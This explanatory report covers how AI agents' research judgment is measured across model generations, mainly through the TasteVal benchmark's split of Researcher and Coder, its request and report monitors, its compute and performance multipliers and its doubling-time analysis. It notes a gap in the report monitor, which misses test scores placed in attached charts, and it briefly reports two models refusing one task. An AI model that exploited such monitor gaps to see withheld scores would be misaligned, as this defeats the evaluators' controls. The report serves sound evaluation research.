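# Tracking the research judgment of AI agents across model generations

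## What is being tracked, and what makes a comparison between models fair?

Research judgment is the ability to decide which problems and experiments are worth pursuing, what their results show, and when to stop or change course. Many papers call it "research taste". AI researchers now study it in language models as well as in people, because these models have begun to do parts of AI research, such as reading papers, coding and running experiments, and reporting the results. Newer models mostly do these tasks better than older ones. It is harder to test whether they also choose better experiments or only write better code.

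Execution, the counterpart of judgment, means carrying out specified work: writing code, debugging, running experiments, raising a stated score. Most tests of AI research ability lean towards execution. In *TastyBench*, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) found many tests of engineering skill and few of anything else, and *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) lists idea generation and curation among the areas that still need more tests. Yilin Huang argues for a change in a 2026 position paper, *Why AI R&D Benchmarks Need to Measure Research Judgment Separately*. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) base *TasteVal*, a test of how well models design experiments, on a definition of research taste that they credit to Huang. It covers choosing problems, choosing experiments and drawing conclusions from results.

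### One project, taken apart

A good example is a task that Jaffe and Sherburn wrote but left out of their test, though they print its instructions. The researcher starts with about five billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages (a token is a word or a piece of one) and must pick 500 million of them to train a small language model. The score is the trained model's average prediction error on clean text, with every language counting equally. The supply is very uneven, with 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin and 12 million of Zulu.

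Problem selection is the part of research judgment that picks the question. This task doesn't test a model's ability to do this, because the task's author has already decided that choosing training text for many languages at once deserves 40 hours on an expensive chip, when the same hours could have gone into a better architecture or a single language.

Experimental judgment is research judgment exercised once the problem is given, starting with the choice of the first experiment. The example in *TasteVal* opens with a reference run that gives each language an equal share, about 55.5 million tokens, and filters nothing. An equal share means going through the whole Zulu pool more than four times, and it isn't obvious whether the fourth pass over the same web pages still lowers the error. The researcher could test that next, or could leave the shares alone and strip out the cookie notices and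 navigation menus. If stripping them lowers the error by 0.01, the researcher has to decide whether this is an improvement or an accident of how the documents were shuffled, whether a repeat run is worthwhile, and when to give up on filtering.

The rest is execution. A program has to count the tokens, build the file of selected documents, start the training run and log the error every 50 steps. If a badly read compressed file crashes the run, finding the fault is also execution.

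The line between execution and judgment isn't always clear. Trying twelve learning rates is execution, and deciding to use the next six hours on learning rates is judgment, but an agent may do both at once and leave no record of a decision. The finished product doesn't help much in separating them. *Decision-Centric Research* (2026) points out that a run can fail at any of several points in a chain of choices and actions, so the end result alone cannot show which choices were sound. A good result can also come from poor judgment, because a fast programmer with poor ideas can try so many of them that one works. The trade outlet R&D World described a trial in which agents did well at execution but struggled with judgment. They set up their own GPU machines and ran hundreds of experiments without human help, but had trouble choosing which hypothesis to test with a week of computing and recognizing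 when an approach was finished.

### The apparatus of a test

A model, in the narrow sense, is the trained network itself, such as Anthropic's Opus 5.0 or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It takes in text and produces text, but it cannot run anything by itself. The scaffold (or harness) is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and a loop in which to act. The model and scaffold together make an agent. Anthropic distinguishes the agent's harness from the evaluation harness, which hands out tasks, records every step and grades the results. A fault in either harness can change a score.

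A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Raw scores mean little without a baseline, which is a reference result on the same tasks. A naive baseline is the score of a thoughtless attempt, and an expert baseline is the score of human specialists working under the same limits as the model. Expert baselines need care because expert results vary widely. *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin, Becker and colleagues, 2024) collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts at seven machine-learning engineering tasks. Eighteen percent of the attempts scored zero, while 24% matched or beat the team's strong reference solutions. "Human level" could therefore mean the typical attempt or the much better best one. Jaffe and Sherburn use the best human attempt on each task, which is a demanding standard.

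A task is easy to grade when it yields a number, such as prediction error. For work that doesn't, such as a proposal for an experiment nobody has run, researchers often use a judge model, a language model that grades another model's output or choices.

### Six things behind every score

A score depends on at least six things: the model, the scaffold, the effort setting (how much the model reasons before it acts), the budget of time and computing, the task set and the grader. Model generations are successive releases ordered by date, ideally within one developer's line. A comparison across generations is meant to vary only the model, but the other five things tend to change too.

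Effort is the easiest to overlook. Jaffe and Sherburn ran Opus 5.0 on six of their tasks at low, medium and maximum effort, and its efficiency rose with each step. A chart comparing last year's model at medium effort with this year's at maximum would therefore show progress even if the two models were identical. They also changed the scaffold so that Opus 5.0 had to keep thinking while its experiments ran. Their central estimate is that it then needed 1.38 times less compute for the same result, but the 95% interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the change may have had no effect. Scaffold changes between measurements are called scaffold drift.

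Running both models in the same software doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust*, a vendor's blog post, describes a newer model that habitually capped the number of rows in its database queries, and so happened to avoid a defect in the harness that penalised the older model. When Buleandra, who works at Anthropic, fixed the defect, much of the newer model's apparent gain disappeared. This is one story from a blog, but the same thing can happen whenever a shared harness has a defect that only one model's habits avoid.

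A test's budget can also favour one generation over another. *TasteVal* gives each run 40 hours of GPU time. After the thirtieth hour, 21% of the runs by OpenAI's GPT-5 still improved their result, compared with 43% of the runs by Anthropic's much newer Fable 5.1. A 30-hour limit would probably have made the gap between the two models look smaller than it is.

The choice of tasks strongly affects a headline figure. Jaffe and Sherburn report that one model's results on different tasks often differ by orders of magnitude, so most of the uncertainty in their figures comes from which tasks are in the set. Two of the newest models also refused one of the eight tasks. When Jaffe and Sherburn rescored every model on the other seven, the two models' results barely changed.

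A task set can also effectively change while its files stay the same. If a solution, or a similar one, appears online and ends up in the next model's training data, the task then tests memory. This is called contamination, a term that also covers a model looking up the answer during the test. A task set is saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish between better models. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* lists both problems among the limits of current benchmarks and gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, which saturated all of Anthropic's own cybersecurity tests.

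Internet access arguably belongs on the list as a seventh item. An agent that searches the web in 2026 can find papers that an agent tested in 2024 could not have found, however good its judgment. *Proof of Time* (Ye, Chen, Tu and colleagues, 2026) cuts the agents off from the network and gives each the same frozen snapshot of papers and leaderboards, so a gain can only come from better use of the same evidence. This makes the test somewhat less realistic, since human researchers look things up.

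*Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (2026) cites earlier findings that models used as graders reward style over substance, and that their ratings of an idea's novelty correlate negatively with how the idea looks in hindsight. For a comparison across generations, a bias toward style is worse than random noise. If newer models write more polished proposals, a judge that favors polish will record an improvement in research judgment when only the prose has improved.

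### Series, snapshots and scores picked up along the way

The cleanest evidence of a trend comes from one team applying one protocol to old and new models alike. Jaffe and Sherburn did this for 20 models released between 2023 and 2026, though with small differences in how the models were run. The two oldest models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, needed a scaffold with simpler actions, and GPT-5.2 ran at a "high" effort setting while the other reasoning models ran at their highest. The simpler scaffold presumably helped the old models, which would make the measured growth a little too small. Such series are rare because they are expensive and because a team can rerun an old model only while its developer still offers it.

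A snapshot tests several current models at once. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) tested six models between 6 and 8 October 2026. Each started from the same recent papers, used the same literature search tool and had the same pair of separate agents carry out its experiments, and all six ran at maximum effort. This is a fair comparison between those six models, but it does not measure the rate of improvement. The clearest gap is between four larger models and two smaller ones, and a larger model is not necessarily a newer one. A small model released this month may do worse than a large one from last winter. A second snapshot under the same protocol a year later would allow a comparison over time.

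Many reported trends come from plotting scores that different teams published at different times against model release dates. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* warns that results can depend on the task setup and the scaffold, which makes such scores hard to compare. In *Measuring what matters*, Bean, Hafner and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences and judged that very few were rigorous enough, which in their view also makes it hard to track advances or compare models. Collected scores can still be useful when the differences are enormous, but they are a poor guide to whether progress has sped up, because a change of scaffold partway through the period can look like an acceleration.

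### Turning two scores into a rate

Researchers usually express a trend as a doubling time, the time in which the measured quantity doubles if its growth is exponential. For two models released a time Δt apart, with scores m₁ and m₂, the doubling time T is

T = Δt · ln 2 / ln(m₂/m₁)

Suppose one model scores 0.5 relative to an expert, and its successor, released eight months later, scores 2.0. The score doubled twice in eight months, so the doubling time T is four months. The formula gives the same result, 8 × 0.693 / 1.386 = 4.

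An estimate of T from only two points is sensitive to errors in the scores. If the true scores in the invented example were 0.6 and 1.7, T would be 5.3 months, and if they were 0.4 and 2.4, it would be 3.1 months. Researchers therefore prefer to plot the natural logarithm of the score against release date for many models and fit a straight line. T is then ln 2 divided by the slope. They also report an interval around T, which is often wide when there are few tasks or few models.

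The formula also works only if the ratio of two scores is meaningful. A success rate of 60% cannot double, because it cannot exceed 100%. On other scales, the ratio depends on where the zero lies. For example, if two raw scores are 50 and 60 (invented again), the second is double the first when measured from a naive baseline of 40, but only one half higher when measured from a baseline of 30. Two teams could therefore report different doubling times from the same runs, so any report of a doubling time needs to state the scale used.

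AI research requires both skilled labour and computing time for experiments. If agents take over the coding, computing time remains scarce, and how much progress a laboratory makes per hour of it depends on which experiments it runs. Models that forecast automated AI research, such as the AI Futures Model, therefore need a figure for how fast agents' research judgment improves. Jaffe and Sherburn note that such figures came from expert opinion until their own measurement. Kanke cites a 2026 risk assessment by METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, which found no evidence that any of four leading laboratories relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions. If agents aren't making those decisions at work, evidence of how well they would make them has to come from purpose-built tests.

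## How can judgment be measured apart from coding skill on the same tasks?

One way to keep coding skill out of a test of judgment is to have the model do no coding. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, drop experiments and ask models only to judge pairs of research proposals, scoring the models on agreement with experienced human researchers. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the experiments but divide the work between two agents. The model under test, the Researcher, decides what to try and interprets the results. A second agent, the Coder, writes and runs the code, and every model and human expert works with the same Coder.

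### The Researcher, the Coder and the monitors

The Researcher has a shell for reading files and keeping notes, a web search, and a command that puts it to sleep until an experiment finishes. The scaffold blocks commands such as python. The Researcher can ask for a training run, a count of the data or anything else it would find informative, but it has to say what to run and why without saying how to program it, and it never sees the Coder's code. It must also use its whole computing budget, so the test doesn't measure how well a model decides when the whole project is finished, although the model can still drop an idea or cancel an experiment.

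The Coder is Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at high effort, running in version 2.1.201 of the company's coding scaffold, Claude Code. The Coder may install packages, fix its own bugs and repeat a run in which it failed to follow the description, but it may not change a setting that the Researcher specified, try a variant of its own or suggest a next step. Its report contains numbers without explanations, so the Researcher has to interpret them. Jaffe and Sherburn don't tell the Coder whether a person or a model wrote the request.

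Instructions alone wouldn't keep the Researcher's judgment separate from coding skill. If the Researcher pasted finished code into its request, the score would again depend on its own coding skill. If it wrote a vague request such as "improve the mix of languages", the score would reflect Opus 4.8's judgment instead. An experiment monitor, which is also Opus 4.8, therefore reads every request before the Coder does. It rejects requests that contain code or low-level optimisations, dictate where files go, leave research decisions open, or would reveal test data. In a trial of 30 requests, its decisions all matched the authors' labels. That is encouraging, but a perfect result on a sample this small is still compatible with an error rate of nearly 10%.

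A report monitor checks the Coder's written report for test scores, research advice and interpretations of the results, and sends the report back if it finds any. It reads only the main text, so it would miss any of these in an attached chart.

### One experiment from request to report

In the multilingual text-selection task, for example, a fixed script trains a tiny model, with about 33.5 million parameters, once on the chosen text. The Researcher controls which documents to include, their order, and a list of training settings such as the learning rate.

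The first request is for the equal-share reference run. It specifies that the Coder should take documents in pool order, restart the Zulu and Basque pools when they run out, shuffle everything with a fixed random seed and leave all training settings at their defaults. The report must include the error for each language and the average, the number of distinct documents, how often each language's text repeats, and the training curve. The experiment monitor allows this request because the Coder can carry it out without making a research decision and can program it however it likes.

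The Coder then writes a program that builds the selection and starts the training script. Meanwhile, the Researcher can watch the training curve live, read papers, plan the next experiment, or cancel the current one, which stops the Coder immediately. Only one experiment can run at a time. Sometimes hours pass with nothing on the curve, and the Researcher can't tell whether the Coder is slow or stuck. The Researcher can ask a Liaison, another copy of Opus 4.8, about progress and errors. The Liaison answers from a snapshot of the Coder's activity and is instructed not to give advice. Human experts asked it a median of 28 questions per run, while about 31% of the model runs never used it.

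When training ends, the Coder scores the new model on a validation set and a test set, which contain the same kind of clean text. The Researcher learns only the validation score. A Researcher who picks the best of 25 attempts by that score will partly pick the luckiest attempt, and the test score avoids this bias because it plays no part in the choice. The Coder has to see the test set to do the scoring, so keeping the test score secret depends on several barriers. The server strips test scores from its messages, the report monitor looks for them, and the Liaison has orders not to mention them.

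The Researcher now has an average error, nine separate errors and the repeat counts. It uses these to decide which language's result to follow up, then writes the next request, and the loop starts again. Opus 5.5 submitted about 24 requests per run, compared with about 49 in the best human attempts. At the end, the Researcher marks one submission as official, and its test score is the result of the run. If the Researcher marks none, the submission with the best validation score is used.

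### Budgets, tasks and experts

Each run gets 40 GPU hours on one Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip, and has to finish within 120 hours of wall-clock time. The GPU hours count down only while the chip is working, so scoring a submission uses them but thinking and reading do not. The Researchers had to ration computing, but the wall-clock limit hardly mattered in practice. The median model run took 48 hours, the median expert worked for 67, and only 1.3% of model runs and no human runs hit the limit.

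The eight tasks are all problems from AI development. Their subjects include data curation, model training and resistance to adversarial prompts, according to *IA pode começar a melhorar a si mesma antes do esperado* (2026), an article in the Brazilian business magazine Exame. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote all the tasks and checked each one by reviewing its specification, studying trial runs by agents, and having a person try first to cheat the scoring and then to solve the task honestly. They have kept the tasks private. Every model attempts each task six times, which makes 48 runs per model.

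The expert baseline comes from 24 recruited specialists, with at least two for each task. According to Exame, they had worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Nvidia and Microsoft Research. The specialists had the same budgets as the models and directed the same Coder through the same monitors, with no AI help beyond what the setup provides. The best human attempt on each task is the baseline for that task.

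### The compute multiplier

The main measure of good judgment is how much computing time it saves. If one researcher needs half as many GPU hours as another to get the same result, the first can get as much from one chip as the second can from two.

To calculate it, plot the test score of each run against the GPU hours used so far. Two runs rarely end at the same score, so the comparison needs a level that both of them reached. The highest such level is the final score of whichever run ended lower. Call it s\*. The compute multiplier is then

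compute multiplier = (GPU hours the expert baseline needed to reach s\*) / (GPU hours the model needed to reach s\*)

In Jaffe and Sherburn's example, the expert needs 40 hours to reach the shared score and the model needs 20, so the multiplier is 40/20 = 2x.

The same formula works for a model that never catches up with the expert. If a model is still improving when its 40 hours run out, and its final score is one the expert reached after four hours, its multiplier is 4/40, or 0.1x (these figures are invented). OpenAI's o1 gets 0.07x, so the experts would have needed less than three hours of computing to match what it achieved with 40.

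Comparing runs at the weaker run's final score is sensible. Comparing at the expert's final score would give no number for a model that never reached it, and comparing at an easy early score would leave out most of the work.

The multiplier is less informative for very strong and very weak models. Once a model has passed the expert's best score, its multiplier depends only on how quickly it got there. Two models that both pass the expert after 20 hours get 2x, even if one then stops improving and the other keeps improving for the remaining 20 hours. A weak model can finish below the expert's first submission. No earlier expert score exists to compare it with, so the formula doesn't distinguish a poor model from a terrible one. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore measure the oldest and newest models against reference models closer to their own level, and convert the results to the expert scale.

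### The performance multiplier, and averaging

The second measure ignores speed and looks at the quality of the final result after the full 40 hours. It puts the score on a scale where a naive baseline is 0 and the best expert attempt is 1:

performance multiplier = (model's score − naive score) / (expert's score − naive score)

The formula also works when lower scores are better. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that on the multilingual task a naive selection gives an error of 5.0, the best expert gets 4.0 and a model gets 3.9. The model's performance multiplier is (3.9 − 5.0)/(4.0 − 5.0) = 1.1, meaning it reduced the error by 10% more than the expert did. If it also reached 4.0 in half the expert's GPU hours, its compute multiplier is 2x. Both multipliers describe the same run, but neither can be calculated from the other.

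Jaffe and Sherburn get one figure per model by combining the six runs on each task, then combining the eight task results. The type of average matters a lot with ratios. If a model is four times as efficient as the expert on one task and a quarter as efficient on another, the arithmetic mean is just over 2, which makes the model look clearly better than the expert. The geometric mean, which is the square root of the two ratios multiplied together, is 1. Because the multipliers vary so much between tasks, an arithmetic mean would mostly reflect the one or two tasks where a model did best.

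The uncertainty ranges come from a bootstrap, which repeats the whole calculation on randomly redrawn data. Each of the 1,000 rounds draws eight tasks from the original eight with repeats allowed, so one task might appear three times and another not at all. It then redraws the runs within each task in the same way. If a model's multiplier depends heavily on one lucky task, it will vary widely between rounds and the range will be wide.

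### What the fixed Coder holds constant

Using the same Coder for every model removes most of the effect of programming skill from the comparison. A coding agent that appeared years after GPT-4 carried out GPT-4's experiments. GPT-4's score is therefore a poor measure of what it could have built on its own in 2023, but the test is meant to measure the quality of its ideas.

But an idea's results still depend on how well the Coder, Opus 4.8, implements it. If the Coder can't get an unusual training method to work, the Researcher who proposed it loses GPU hours, even if the idea was sound. More ambitious proposals might succeed with a stronger Coder. Jaffe and Sherburn list a newer Coder among the changes that could substantially raise the models' performance. But the experts would get the newer Coder too, so it's unclear whether the multipliers would rise or fall. The Coder also adds some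 noise, because it can correctly implement the same description in slightly different ways.

The split also doesn't remove everything that a programmer would recognise as skill. The Researcher has to know roughly how many GPU hours an experiment will take and describe the experiment completely. GPT-3.5, the weakest of the old OpenAI models tested, had more than half of its requests rejected. Rejections use no GPU hours, so they don't lower the score directly, but a model that can't write a complete request can't get its idea tested. I would count most of this as part of designing an experiment, though someone with a narrower idea of judgment might not.

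The tasks also limit how far the result generalizes. All eight run on a single chip, and scoring them usually takes under ten minutes, with little noise. Frontier research seldom offers such a clear signal of progress. Jaffe and Sherburn rated their tasks at an average of 7.5 on METR's 16-point list of "messiness" factors, against about 3.7 for METR's own earlier tasks, but they assigned the rating themselves and say that some of the most important factors are missing. The headline result of 2.3x for Opus 5.5 applies only to these tasks, and Exame warns its readers that it doesn't make the model 2.3 times better than a researcher at research in general.

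### How high is the human bar?

The best human attempt is a demanding standard partly because the models' figures combine all six of their runs, good and bad, while weaker human attempts do not count. The compute multiplier sets a still higher standard when the experts are the reference, because their curve shows the fewest GPU hours that any attempt on the task needed to reach each score. A model may therefore be compared with a composite expert who has one person's fast start and another's strong finish.

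The baseline also depends on how many people attempted each task. The best of four attempts will usually beat the best of two, so recruiting more specialists would probably have lowered every model's multiplier. With 24 people spread over eight tasks, the baseline is a good result by a few capable specialists, and the best researchers in each field might well do better.

The bar may also be too low, because researchers usually write or at least read their own code, and here they had to work through written requests to an agent whose code they couldn't see. The best human attempts had 5.6 requests rejected per run, compared with 0.5 for Opus 5.5. Three quarters of the rejected human requests were too vague. The experts did learn, and their rejection rate was 69% lower in the last ten GPU hours than in the first ten. Jaffe and Sherburn don't take the rejections as clear evidence that the setup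 held the experts back, since a rejected request uses no computing. But learning to write for the Coder still takes an expert's attention. Letting some of the experts do their own coding would show how much this matters. The published check of splitting the roles covers only Opus 4.8, which did about equally well when it played both.

### Could a Claude Coder favour Claude Researchers?

The Coder, both monitors and the Liaison are Claude Opus 4.8, and three of the four highest-scoring models in the standard setup are also Anthropic's. A Claude Researcher might phrase its requests in a way that a Claude Coder is especially likely to understand as intended. It might also be better at guessing how the Coder will fill in small details that a description leaves open. The experiment monitor might also overrate the clarity of prose that resembles its own.

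The rejection counts give a little evidence about whether the monitor favours Claude. It rejected about 2.2% of the requests from Opus 5.5 and 2.4% of those from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Among slightly older models, it rejected 1.2% of the requests from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 4.0% of those from Anthropic's Opus 4.7. A strong bias towards Claude would probably have shown up more clearly in these rates, but they can't rule out a weak one, because nobody knows how many of each model's requests deserved rejection.

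There is no such evidence for the Coder, so whether it favours its own family is unknown. The run in which Opus 4.8 played both roles doesn't help, because it involved no other developer's model. Such a bias would most distort comparisons between developers. If it gave every Claude model the same percentage advantage, it would cancel out in comparisons between Claude generations and leave the growth rate within Anthropic's line unchanged. Testing for the bias would require rerunning a few Claude and GPT models with a Coder from a different developer and checking whether their order changes.

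## How fast has experimental judgment improved, and why do two scores disagree?

Jaffe and Sherburn's results run from OpenAI's GPT-4 of June 2023 to Anthropic's Opus 5.5 of September 2026. The newest model is about 85 times as efficient as the oldest on the compute multiplier, and improvement on that score sped up sharply at the end of 2025. Its final results are about five times as good on the performance multiplier, which is calculated from the same runs, and Jaffe and Sherburn find no clear change of pace in that score.

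The table gives nine of the 20 models, oldest first. On both scales, 1 is the best expert attempt.

| Model | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Performance multiplier (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 (0.06–0.55) |
| o1 | 0.07 (0.03–0.14) | 0.22 (0.06–0.48) |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 (0.22–0.73) |
| Opus 4.5 | 0.12 (0.05–0.24) | 0.37 (0.11–0.79) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 (0.39–0.98) |
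| GPT-5.5 | 0.47 (0.24–1.11) | 0.84 (0.55–1.13) |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 (0.80–1.37) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 (0.94–1.32) |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 (1.01–1.31) |

In the standard setup, Opus 5.5 is the only model that beats the expert baseline by more than the margin of error. The next two, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at 1.72 and GPT-6 Astra at 1.60, have intervals that reach well below 1, and it's unclear from the data which of them is better. The models were also much cheaper than the experts. An average Opus 5.5 run cost $282 in model fees and chip time, while an expert's run cost $9,123, mostly in salary. Jaffe and Sherburn think agents could do significantly better with a budget equal to the cost of the experts.

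### Did progress really speed up?

If the compute multipliers had grown at a steady rate, they would fall on a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but they don't fit one well. The oldest and newest models lie above the best-fit line and those from the middle of the period lie below it, as they would if growth had been slow at first and then sped up.

To test whether this could be due to chance, Jaffe and Sherburn split the series in two at one model's release date, fitted a separate line to each part, and measured how much better the two lines fitted than one. They repeated this for every release date that left at least three models on each side. The fit improved most when they split the series at 11 December 2025, the day OpenAI released GPT-5.2. Two lines split there account for 96% of the variation, compared with 82% for a single line.

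Two lines always fit at least as well as one, though, and choosing the best of many break dates improves the fit further. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore generated 3,000 artificial series with constant growth and scatter taken from the real data, then searched each for a break in the same way. Fewer than one in a thousand showed as large an improvement in fit as the real series (p < 0.001), so random variation around steady growth is an unlikely explanation for the break.

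The compute multiplier doubled every 14.0 months before the break and every 3.0 months after it (interval 1.7 to 5.0 months). The earlier figure is much less certain, with an interval of 6.6 to 54 months, partly because only six of the models in the fit came out before GPT-5.2.

The same search on the performance multiplier also picks 11 December 2025, but there the second line helps less, and 12% of the artificial series did at least as well (p = 0.12). Jaffe and Sherburn therefore keep a single line, with a doubling time of 14.6 months and an interval of 8.4 to 29.8. This doesn't prove that the performance multiplier grew at a steady rate. It means that 17 scattered points are too few to rule steady growth out. (The fits leave out three of the 20 models, Kimi K2.5, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3, because they weren't at the frontier when they came out.)

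The date of the break is less certain than its existence. When Jaffe and Sherburn resampled the tasks and runs 1,000 times, the search placed the break at 11 December in 48% of the rounds and at the release of GPT-5.4 in 20%. In most of the others, it fell on another release close by. The interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months accounts for this uncertainty, and would narrow to 2.3 to 4.8 months if the date were known.

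The result also held up when the method changed. One concern was the conversion between reference models, because the ratio between two references differs by up to ninefold from task to task. Another was that the two separate lines don't have to meet, so the jump from Opus 4.5 at 0.12 to GPT-5.2 at 0.28 might have distorted the slopes. Comparing every model directly with the experts, or forcing the lines to meet, made little difference. The median doubling time stayed between 2.5 and 3.0 months across all the variations. Dropping the two newest models weakened the evidence most, but 82% of the rounds still showed a break.

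### The trend is firmer than the individual scores

The three-month doubling time is more certain than the wide intervals in the table suggest, because most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which moves all the models' multipliers in the same direction. If the eight tasks happen to suit language models, the multipliers of GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 are both too high, but the ratio between them, which determines the doubling time, is much less affected. Jaffe and Sherburn are therefore more confident in the trend than in any one model's value.

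Scores also grew within each of the two main developers' lines. OpenAI's rose from 0.28 for GPT-5.2 to 1.60 for GPT-6 Astra in about nine months, despite a dip to 0.21 for GPT-5.4. Anthropic's rose from 0.40 for Opus 4.6 to 2.30 for Opus 5.5 in seven or eight months. Both increases are nearly sixfold. A Claude Coder that favours Claude Researchers could have raised Anthropic's scores, but it can't explain why OpenAI's rose almost as fast.

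Thinking time is a harder problem, because Jaffe and Sherburn ran nearly every reasoning model at its highest effort setting, and that setting has changed over the years. Opus 4.5 had an allowance of 24,000 thinking tokens, whereas its successor, Opus 4.6, ran at "max". OpenAI's top setting was "high" for GPT-5 and "xhigh" for GPT-5.5. In a comparison of effort settings on only six tasks, Opus 5.0 scored 0.58 at low effort, 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at maximum. Going from low to maximum effort therefore more than doubled the score, which is equivalent to over three months of progress at the recent rate.

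Some of the growth since 2025 may thus come from models thinking for longer before each experiment, but probably not all of it. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 both ran at the "high" setting, and GPT-5.2 scored more than twice as well, though the same setting needn't mean the same amount of thinking. The source of the gain hardly matters to a laboratory that only wants good experiments, but it does matter to anyone who wants to credit the trained network alone.

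No other team seems to have replicated the trend as of mid-October 2026. The tasks are private, so an outside team would need either access to them or a comparable set of its own, along with new expert baselines.

### Why a small gain in score can be a large saving in compute

From GPT-5.5 to Opus 5.5, the compute multiplier rose from 0.47 to 2.30, almost fivefold, while the performance multiplier rose from 0.84 to 1.14, or 36%. Most of the gap between these two increases is what one would expect if returns to compute diminish.

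In a toy example with invented numbers, each doubling of GPU hours adds 0.1 to the score, and the expert ends at 1.00 after 40 hours. An older model needs twice as many GPU hours as the expert to reach any given score, and a newer model needs half as many.

| Toy example: score after | 5 hours | 10 hours | 20 hours | 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Expert | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
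| Newer model | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.10 |

The older model finishes at 0.90, a score the expert reached after 20 hours, so its compute multiplier is 20/40 = 0.5x. The newer model takes 20 hours to reach the expert's final score of 1.00, so its multiplier is 40/20 = 2x. The multiplier quadrupled, while the final score rose 22%, from 0.90 to 1.10. The multiplier rose more because it measures hours, and late in a run, when the curve is nearly flat, the expert would need many more hours to improve the score even slightly.

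In symbols, if M is the compute multiplier, P the performance multiplier and b the gain in score per doubling of compute, then on such a curve

P = 1 + b · log₂ M

Each doubling of M adds the same fixed amount to P. If M grows exponentially, P rises in a straight line.

The measured results roughly follow this formula near human level. With b set to 0.13, it converts GPT-5.5's 0.47 to 0.86 and Opus 5.5's 2.30 to 1.16, close to the measured 0.84 and 1.14. It fits the old models badly, predicting 0.50 for o1 against a measured 0.22.

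The toy curve explains why the two gains differ in size, but it doesn't fully explain why only one of them speeds up. If each doubling of M adds a fixed amount to P, then P should also have climbed faster once M did. In absolute terms, it did. The performance multiplier rose by 0.31 in the 26 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and by 0.44 in the roughly nine months between GPT-5.2 and Opus 5.5. But a doubling time depends on ratios, and the gain of 0.31 more than doubled GPT-4's low score, while the gain of 0.44 raised GPT-5.2's by only 63%. Comparing pairs of models is crude, and other pairs would give other numbers, but the finding of "no acceleration" applies to percentage growth and would probably look different on a linear scale.

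*ai benchmarking has a y axis problem*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes the common practice of plotting benchmark scores over time and looking for speed-ups and inflection points. Here, whether there is a significant speed-up or inflection point depends on the choice of vertical axis.

Averaging and run length have smaller effects on the comparison. Jaffe and Sherburn combine the six runs on a task with a geometric mean for the compute multiplier and an arithmetic mean for the performance multiplier, so a model that simply becomes more reliable gains more on the compute multiplier. For example, if a model has one run at 0.25 and one at 1, raising the bad run to 1 doubles the geometric mean, from 0.5 to 1, but increases the arithmetic mean by only 60%, from 0.625 to 1. The two measures disagree most at the full budget. If every run had stopped after five GPU hours, the performance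 multiplier would have doubled every 10.5 months instead of every 14.6, and the compute multiplier's recent doubling time would have been longer than three months.

### Which figure to use

The compute multiplier is the right figure for estimating how much faster research would go if a model directed the experiments. Each run used one chip and did one experiment at a time, so 2x means the same result in half the time on the same hardware, not the same result on half as many chips. A larger cluster can run more experiments at once, but the researcher gets no extra rounds of learning from the results.

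The performance multiplier is more useful to someone with a fixed budget who wants to know how good the finished product will be. Opus 5.5 improved on the naive baseline by 14% more than the best expert did, which is a respectable lead but much smaller than 2.3x suggests.

Press coverage has focused on the faster trend. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, now thinks self-improving AI is more likely to become possible in 2027 than in 2028. NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) lists the three-month doubling among his reasons. Exame gives both doubling times and cautions that the shorter one doesn't mean models' general intelligence is doubling every three months.

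### What newer models do differently

Older models tended to stop trying new approaches early in a run. Jaffe and Sherburn found that o1, for example, often struggled to improve much on its first working solution and usually spent the rest of its budget trying different training settings on it. Recent models are more likely to keep finding improvements late in the run.

AI agents are still worse than the experts at judging whether a result is real or just noise. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human researchers used their first experiment to measure how much the score varied between identical runs, and later dismissed any single-run improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, so it had little way of telling a real gain of 0.01 from a lucky one. It still scored above the expert baseline on average,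 possibly because the scoring had little noise. Rarely repeating experiments could do far more harm on a noisier problem.

Fable 5.1 also packs several training runs into one experiment, whereas the human experts usually changed one thing at a time, so the number of requests it made understates how much it tried. But cancelling a bundled experiment stops the promising runs along with the unpromising ones. Fable 5.1 cancelled 0.62 experiments per run, typically because of a bug, compared with 5.38 in the best human attempts.

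Some of these habits can change without a new model. When the scaffold made Opus 5.0 keep thinking while its experiments ran, the model often wrote down numerical predictions in advance and listed the conditions for stopping an experiment. It also searched the literature more widely. Its cancellations rose from 1.25 to 3.40 per run.

Models have improved unevenly at choosing which submission to hand in. The weakest and strongest models usually handed in a submission close to the best one they had produced. Models in between made substantially worse choices. OpenAI's o3 was the outlier, sometimes choosing a submission whose validation score was a poor guide to its test score.

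### No inventions so far

A higher multiplier could come from original ideas or from better use of old ones. To see which, Jaffe and Sherburn had Fable 5.0 sort 540 official submissions, 30 from each of 18 models, into four classes. Fable 5.0 could search the web for precedents and had up to 100 turns for each submission.

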